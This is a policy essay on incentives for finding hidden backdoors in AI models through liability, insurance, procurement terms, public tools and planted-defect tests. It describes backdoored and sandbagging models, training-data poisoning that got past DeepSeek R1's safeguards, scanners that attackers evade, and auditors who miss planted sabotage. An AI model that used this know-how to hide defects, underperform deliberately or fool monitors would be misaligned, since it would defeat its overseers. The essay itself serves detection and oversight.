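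Text access can still be useful. The best tool in the AuditBench study worked without access to the model's weights, but it had to bypass the usual chat format. Testers can't use that tool if a developer gives them only the chat window its customers use. Detecting a model that underperforms on purpose may also require permission to train it.

Outside testers can easily get access to open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing permission, because the Chinese company publishes their weights. The developer of a closed model usually decides who gets access. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic on detecting deliberate underperformance by models, but an institute that relies on cooperation has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

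Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including source code. It can use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it has complied, or to investigate a major risk.

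Developers also choose who sees a model before its general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a real example of the limited release they analyse. The recipients were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own software, which may reveal a lot about what the model can do, but they weren't searching Mythos itself for backdoors.

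### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. If they are that slow, a statute should give an agency the power to choose and replace the tests rather than name a particular scanner, which could be out of date before the law takes effect.

In November 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block training it considered too risky. The proposal resembles the testing and approval that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, except that the government could step in before a model exists.

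Evaluators inside a laboratory could examine weights and training records without the developer having to send them anywhere, which removes the developer's best excuse for refusing access. They would also work daily with the people they are supposed to check. Duflo and colleagues cite researchers who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since auditors there became much more honest when their pay and assignments changed. Who employs the evaluators therefore matters more than whether they work inside the laboratory.

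Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that dominant firms shape the rules in their own favor. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford tests that would ruin a small competitor. In the running example, the right search costs $15 million for a model that could do $5 billion of harm, but $3.5 million for a model that could do a tenth as much. A rule requiring the $15 million search for both models would make the second developer spend more than four times the right amount.

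Amodei's plan partly avoids this by applying only to the leading laboratories, so most of the cost would fall on Anthropic and its closest rivals. The objection is stronger for the content of the tests, because the companies know far more about testing than any agency does and could steer the agency towards tests that their own models pass. Planted defects would help here too, because they show whether a test can find defects.

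### A tool that halves the cost of detection

Governments can also make searching cheaper. Suppose a public laboratory releases a tool that finds as much with one dollar as developers now find with two. As in the earlier case of an easier search, the developer still spends $3.5 million but finds the defect 75% of the time instead of 50%. Each dollar finds more, which is a reason to spend more, but the developer also reaches the point where another dollar isn't worth spending sooner. When the cost halves, the two effects happen to cancel, because 2.5 × ln 4 is the same number as 5 × ln 2. Better tools still would reduce spending:

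| Cost of detection compared with today | Developer spends ($m) | Chance of finding the defect | Expected harm to everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3.5 | 50% | 50.0 |
| Half | 3.5 | 75% | 25.0 |
| A quarter | 2.6 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| A tenth | 1.5 | 95% | 5.0 |

In the last row, a developer with no liability finds the defect as often as a strictly liable developer using today's tools, but spends a tenth as much. A regulator who judged progress by detection budgets would mistake this drop in spending for a decline.

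Better tools can also lead developers that had stopped looking for defects to start again. The developer that faced a $300 million delay if it found a defect spent nothing on detection. With the tool that halves the cost, it would spend $1.2 million and find the defect 38% of the time.

For the ten developers in the earlier example, such a tool would prevent $250 million of expected harm. A research programme with a one-in-ten chance of producing it would therefore be worth up to $25 million. Real programmes are harder to value, because nobody knows how many models have hidden defects or how much a new method will help.

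### What governments have paid for

The American TrojAI programme, run by the intelligence agencies' research arm, is the main public effort to detect backdoors. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. British public money helped pay for the sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues. Both projects published their failures along with their successes. A company selling a scanner has less reason to publish its failures, but buyers need them to judge how much to trust a clean result.

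Banerjee and Aarne want TrojAI's successor to focus on models that secretly serve an attacker. Some teams would plant defects and others would look for them. This design is sensible because an attacker who knows how a published scanner works can train a model to evade it, as Khilar did. Funding attacks as well as defences would expose such weaknesses early. Testers could also keep some methods secret, so that passing the public scanner wouldn't guarantee passing the official one.

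The other two proposed programmes would protect the computers on which companies train models, and develop ways to use a model safely even if it may have been compromised. The second could limit the harm when detection fails. For example, an agent that can't open a patient's file without permission does less damage even if nobody finds its backdoor.

Public money could also fund better filters for training data. In 2025, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be to stop such attacks. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker facing a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text would have to plant 250,000. For a very large model, that is still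 only 0.00029% of the training text. They assume that the filter never discards good text, and that 250 documents would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the original experiments. Still, their calculation suggests that filters can make an attack more work without ruling it out.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose that the government test AI companies' security by staging attacks on them with their consent. The proposal is modeled on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools against American military networks and critical infrastructure. The weaknesses it exposed led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. In the AI version, intelligence staff would try to break into a company's systems, while private security firms would try to poison a model on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer in the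 first year. By the third year, the exercise could be compulsory for companies with large federal contracts. The most valuable result for detection would be whether the company's own staff noticed the planted defect.

### Conditions in purchasing contracts

A government can use its contracts to require suppliers to search for hidden defects, without passing a new law. Some agencies are very large customers. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

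In the running example, increasing spending on the search from $3.5 million to $15.0 million raises the developer's own expected cost by about $7 million. Any customer who brings the developer more profit than that can get the full search by threatening to go elsewhere, which also benefits everyone else who uses the same model. The developer could search only a special government edition, so the contract should cover the general model that edition is based on.

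A buyer should be careful about demanding a clean scan, because a supplier that must produce one will look for a lenient scanner. It is better to specify the search:

- The supplier describes its methods, and how often they miss planted defects in models of similar size.
- The buyer's own testers can examine the weights, on the supplier's premises if necessary, and again after each major update.
- The supplier provides a digital fingerprint of the version that was searched, which changes if anyone alters the weights, and proves that the same version is running.
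- The buyer can suspend payment or leave without penalty if a serious defect turns up.

Buyers also need to decide which attackers they worry about. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against criminals and disgruntled employees with up to $1 million and about ten skilled people. The middle level would defend against ordinary operations by foreign intelligence services, with up to $10 million and about 100 people. The highest would defend against a state's top-priority operation, with close to $1 billion and 1,000 people. A hospital might ask for the lowest level and a defence ministry for the highest, although they accept that some of the technology for the highest level doesn't exist yet.

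A single clinic has no such bargaining power, but clinics can buy as a group. If the developer makes a yearly profit of $20,000 from each clinic, a group of 350 would bring it $7 million a year, the amount needed to get the full search of one new model annually.

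## Combining the measures and checking whether they work

A purchasing contract, a liability rule and a testing duty all act on the same developer, so the effect of each depends on which others are already in place. A legislator therefore can't choose the measures that work best on their own and add up their benefits.

### Each measure alone

The table collects the results for the running example, in which every $3.5 million of searching halves the chance of missing the defect.

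| Measure | Who bears the $5,000m loss from a missed defect | Detection spending ($m) | Chance of finding the defect | Expected harm left ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Developer 500, customers 1,500, third parties 3,000 | 3.5 | 50% | 50.0 |
| Buyers see the search and pay for it | Developer 2,000 (1,500 of it through lost revenue), third parties 3,000 | 10.4 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| Strict liability, all losses proved | Developer 5,000 | 15.0 | 95% | 5.0 |
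| Strict liability, 30% of others' losses proved | Developer 1,850, victims 3,150 | 10.0 | 86% | 13.5 |
| Strict liability, developer can lose only $1,000m | Developer 1,000, victims 4,000 | 6.9 | 75% | 25.0 |
| Negligence, court accepts a $3.5m search | As with no measure | 3.5 | 50% | 50.0 |
| Duty to publish defects, each costing the developer $100m | As with no measure | 2.4 | 37.5% | 62.5 |
| Strict liability with full insurance at a flat premium | Developer 500, insurer 4,500 | 3.5 | 50% | 50.0 |
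| The same insurance, premium fully reflects detection | Developer 500, insurer 4,500 | 15.0 | 95% | 5.0 |
| Required $15.0m search, honestly checked | As with no measure | 15.0 | 95% | 5.0 |
| Public tool that halves the cost of detection | As with no measure | 3.5 | 75% | 25.0 |

Every measure that reaches 95% requires either that victims can prove what harmed them or that an insurer or inspector can tell a thorough search from a careless one. The public tool achieves less, but it works even if nobody outside the company can judge the search.

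### Two or three measures together

Suppose victims can prove 30% of their losses and the developer also has the cheaper tool. The developer then spends $6.7 million and finds the defect 93% of the time. With today's tools and the same liability rule, it would spend $3.3 million more and miss the defect twice as often.

The benefits overlap, however. With no measures in place, detection spending and remaining harm cost society $53.5 million per model. Liability for 30% of others' losses alone saves $30 million of that, and the tool alone saves $25 million. Together they save $40 million. An impact assessment that evaluates each measure separately and adds up the results will overstate the savings at $55 million, which is more than the whole cost.

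The next table adds two tests of the example. In the first, defects are a quarter as common, occurring in 0.5% of models. In the second, half of the defects are impossible to find, however much the developer spends on searching.

| Package | Spending ($m) | Chance of finding the defect | The same if defects are rarer | The same if half are undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
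| Tool alone | 3.5 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 30% of losses proved | 10.0 | 86% | 46% | 36% |
| 30% proved, with the tool | 6.7 | 93% | 73% | 43% |
| Losses limited to $1,000m, with the tool | 5.2 | 87.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| The same, plus $2,000m of insurance that passes on half of any fall in claims | 6.9 | 94% | 75% | 44% |
| 30% proved, with the tool and buyers who pay for the search | 7.9 | 96% | 83% | 46% |

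Combining liability with the tool works better than using either alone in every column. The tool by itself is less dependable because, if defects are rare, a developer that bears only its own losses won't search even at half the price. Free scanners are therefore a poor substitute for giving the developer a reason to run them.

A fixed budget can also become too large when the defect rate or the tools change. If 0.5% of models are defective, the best search costs $8.0 million, and requiring $15.0 million would add $7.0 million of spending to prevent $3.8 million of harm. With the cheaper tool, the best search costs $9.2 million, so $15.0 million would again be too much. A statute should therefore set a catch rate that an agency can revise, instead of an amount to spend.

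### A defect that no test can find

If every defect were undetectable, all the packages would leave the full $100 million of expected harm in place. The best amount to spend on searching would be zero, so a duty to scan would waste money. Liability would still be useful, because a developer can reduce harm without finding its cause.

Suppose that stricter limits on what the model can open or change would cost $15 million and halve the damage. A developer that bears only its own losses would avoid $5 million in losses, so it would not add the limits. If it also had to pay for 30% of other people's losses, it would avoid $18.5 million, so it would add them.

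The European defence for defects that nobody could have discovered removes developers' liability incentive to limit the damage from such defects. The defence is sensible if the only purpose of liability is to encourage developers to search for defects, but harmful if they can limit the damage in other ways. A legislator could allow the defence only to a developer that had given the model no more access than its task required.

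### Measures that need each other

Insurers can price only the losses that somebody may have to pay for. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a Californian policy paper, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that compulsory insurance has the same limit. If gaps in the law, legal immunity or weak enforcement let a developer avoid paying, its premium no longer reflects the risk. In the example, if victims can prove only 30% of their losses, even a perfectly priced policy brings detection spending to $10.0 million, not $15.0 million.

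Weil and Arnold also think liability and transparency complement each other. A clinic that knows how a developer tested its model can negotiate who pays for which failures, but the patient has no contract to negotiate. They compare liability to a price on carbon, since publishing reasonably clear climate science for decades did not make polluters pay for the damage. The comparison is weaker for hidden defects. They expect that courts will generally be able to attribute harm to a particular AI system, but this is least likely when a quiet backdoor causes the harm. They also accept that lawsuits work worst where injuries are common even when everyone is careful, and they give health care, the clinic's own field, as the example.

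Some measures do harm when combined. A duty to publish defects can do more to discourage the search for them under negligence than under strict liability, so a legislator who cannot pass strict liability should keep defect reports confidential.

### What a safe harbour should buy

A safe harbour can improve or ruin detection, depending on the search it requires. Suppose victims can prove 30% of their losses, so the developer spends $10.0 million on detection. Suppose the law then offers the developer complete protection from their claims if it obtains a certificate.

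| Search needed for the certificate | What the developer does | Chance of finding the defect |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate on offer | Spends $10.0m | 86% |
| $3.5m | Takes the certificate | 50% |
| $14.0m | Takes the certificate | 94% |
| $15.0m | Refuses it and spends $10.0m | 86% |

The developer accepts any requirement up to about $14.4 million, because protection from lawsuits is worth the extra searching. A certificate that requires slightly more than that achieves nothing, and a token one is much worse than none. Victims also lose their compensation in both cases where the developer takes the certificate. Weil and Arnold think that trading protection from lawsuits for light duties such as transparency would be historically unusual and greatly weaken developers' reasons to do anything the law did not explicitly require.

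The RISE Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, proposes such a trade by offering developers conditional immunity for their products' errors. The text on congress.wiki defines a model card as a published account at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". If those peers hardly look for backdoors, an account with little detail about them would meet that definition.

California's SB 813, on independent organisations that verify AI systems, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In an early draft, certification gave developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A co-founder of Fathom, which backed the bill, said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the 2026 version would change the type of protection. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors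 with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Those standards will matter more for detecting defects than the number of registered auditors.

A safe harbour for AI developers could attract many reports of harmless oddities. Under a similar policy for pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the policy did seem to encourage some firms to audit themselves. But the firms typically uncovered minor violations, and their cases were more likely than ordinary enforcement cases to concern paperwork rather than emissions. Protection for AI developers should therefore depend on the quality of their search, not the number of reports.

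### The order in which to introduce them

Four measures can start immediately:

1. Public money for detection tools, and for a stock of models with planted defects.
2. Guidance on what companies may record and share.
3. A duty to describe each search and to report confirmed defects to an agency in confidence.
4. A liability rule that makes harm easier to prove.

Liability belongs in this group because court cases take years and because, as Weil and Arnold point out, it doesn't require politicians to agree in advance on how large the risk is. The main objection to moving early is that development may shift to countries with weaker rules. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's court judgments, but those would also take years.

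Safe harbours and compulsory insurance should wait until testers have used planted defects to show that they can recognise a good search. Before then, a certificate may reward token testing, and full insurance at a flat premium may make developers search less.

It is harder to decide when to give an agency the power to block a release. An agency without reliable tests would use the power almost at random, but if the first statute leaves it out, the legislature may not return to the subject for a decade. The first statute could grant the power but initially let the agency use it only against developers that refuse to let testers examine the weights.

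### Three cases

A large developer with a closed model controls access to the weights and has money to lose, so liability, outside testers with access to the weights, and published descriptions of the search suit it well. If buyers pay for the search and the developer has the cheaper tool, it finds the defect 96% of the time, even if victims can prove only 30% of their losses. A developer that could not pay for a large accident should also carry insurance whose premium depends on detection.

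An open-weight model may have no solvent party behind it. The developer may have dissolved, or may have no assets in the country where the harm occurs, which makes a judgment against it hard to enforce. Holding the businesses that use the model liable won't get them to search for hidden defects if each has too little at stake.

Anyone can examine the weights, so a public laboratory can search them for defects. Suppose $4.5 billion of harm would still fall on users and strangers. With the cheaper tool, the laboratory should spend $9.0 million to reduce the expected harm from $90 million to $2.5 million. It could then publish a digital fingerprint of the version it searched, and the law could treat running an unsearched copy as careless.

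**A small firm that adapts someone else's model.** The clinic's app maker cannot afford a $15 million search and should not have to repeat one, but it should be responsible for any defects its own fine-tuning adds. Suppose fine-tuning has a 2% chance of introducing a defect that would do $100 million of harm, and the firm can lose only $20 million. A weight comparison that costs $50,000, including staff time, and catches 80% of such defects would reduce the firm's expected loss by $320,000 and society's by $1.6 million. The firm therefore has reason to run the test even though it could not pay for most of the harm.

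If the base model is closed, the firm can't run the comparison. It needs a contract that requires the developer to describe its search for defects, test the adapted version and accept responsibility for defects in the base model.

### Why counting disasters is not enough

A regulator will want to know whether a package of measures is working before a serious defect gets through. If an industry releases ten models a year like the one in the example, the chance of five years without a missed defect is 61% with no measures and 93% with partial liability and the cheaper tool. Five years without a missed defect would therefore be only weak evidence that the package works.

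Planted defects provide evidence much faster, and other fields have used them for years. At many airports, a system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran 1,184 tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security, and screeners caught the item in 79% of them. Screeners who did better on the fake images also did better on the real items, so the fake images measured a skill relevant to finding real threats.

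But in the early periods, a modestly reliable ranking of screeners (0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect) required about 100 planted images per screener. By the last half-year it required 189, because average scores had climbed so high that good screeners were hard to tell apart. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

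Human testers can't realistically search for a hundred planted defects each in AI models. At 48 hours per model, the pace of the sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues, testing a hundred models would take 4,800 hours. An agency could pool the results of many human teams, and use large sets of planted defects to test automatic scanners.

### How planted tests go wrong

The American intelligence programme on backdoors did this for scanners. Its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with planted backdoors, and ran each team's software on models withheld from the teams, using computers with no internet connection. Reese and colleagues report that scanners often did better on the models the teams had practised on than on the withheld ones.

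Even a scanner with a perfect score could miss less reliable backdoors. In one round with language models, the official set included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four scanners separated those models perfectly from clean ones. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same scanners' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on a different task, weaker backdoors made little difference to the results. The agency should therefore include unreliable triggers among its plants, since an attacker who can try many times doesn't need one that always works.

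People can also recognise a test. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) let local staff run covert tests at airports, then hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. Officials at seven of ten airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The difference shrank after TSA headquarters began discussing the results with local managers. But it did not track whether airports carried out the recommended improvements, and almost 14% of airports submitted no threat-image data in 2013.

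Testers from outside the TSA found much worse results. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* recounts that in 2015, government auditors got weapons and fake explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts. Fortune (2017) put the failure rate in a later round at around 80%. The contrast with the European airport's 79% success rate is partly due to different tests, since the American auditors in 2015 hid items on their bodies, while the European figure covers baggage. The contrast is still a reason not to let developers evaluate their own work.

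A forensic laboratory in Houston has shown that staff can be tested without noticing. Its quality division, which is separate from the analysts, created mock cases with invented names and addresses and sent the evidence through the police property room. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 mock cases from 2015 to 2018, of which staff recognized only 51 as tests. An outside body could check a developer's own search team in the same way, by slipping altered models into the team's normal queue.

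Testers who know a test is under way have an advantage over real inspectors. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes auditors who had trouble finding planted sabotage even after learning that half the records contained it. People miss rare targets more often, so auditors could do even worse at a 2% defect rate.

### Four indicators

| Indicator | How someone could game it | What would make that harder |
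|---|---|---|
| Share of released models that outsiders have searched | Offer testers minor models, or only a chat window | Weight each model by its number of users, and count only searches with access to the weights |
| Catch rate on planted defects | Tune the scanner to old plants, recognise the test, or flag everything | Use new plants from a separate team, deduct for false alarms, and ask for evidence with each accusation |
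| Time from finding a defect to fixing it | Record the finding late, or call a partial repair a fix | Start the clock when a tester first reproduces the behaviour, and let an outsider test the repaired model |
| Difference in premium between thorough and careless searchers | Give discounts for paperwork, or insure through a subsidiary | Compare premiums with catch rates on planted defects, and leave out subsidiaries |

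Of these measures, a short repair time is the easiest to misread. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, and repairs can also make a model worse at its ordinary tasks, so a developer that takes three months may have done a better job than one that takes three days. The agency should publish the share of repairs that pass a second search alongside the average repair time.

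If every developer searches thoroughly, their premiums will be similar even when insurers take detection into account. An insurer could show that its prices respond to detection by quoting for two hypothetical developers that differ only in how well they search.

None of these figures would prove that a particular law caused an improvement, since tools and models change every year. There are too few leading developers for a good comparison between those under a new rule and those outside it. But far more firms adapt models, so a regulator could choose some of them at random for free scans and outside checks in the first year, compare how many planted defects they and the other firms caught, and then extend the programme to the rest in the second year.
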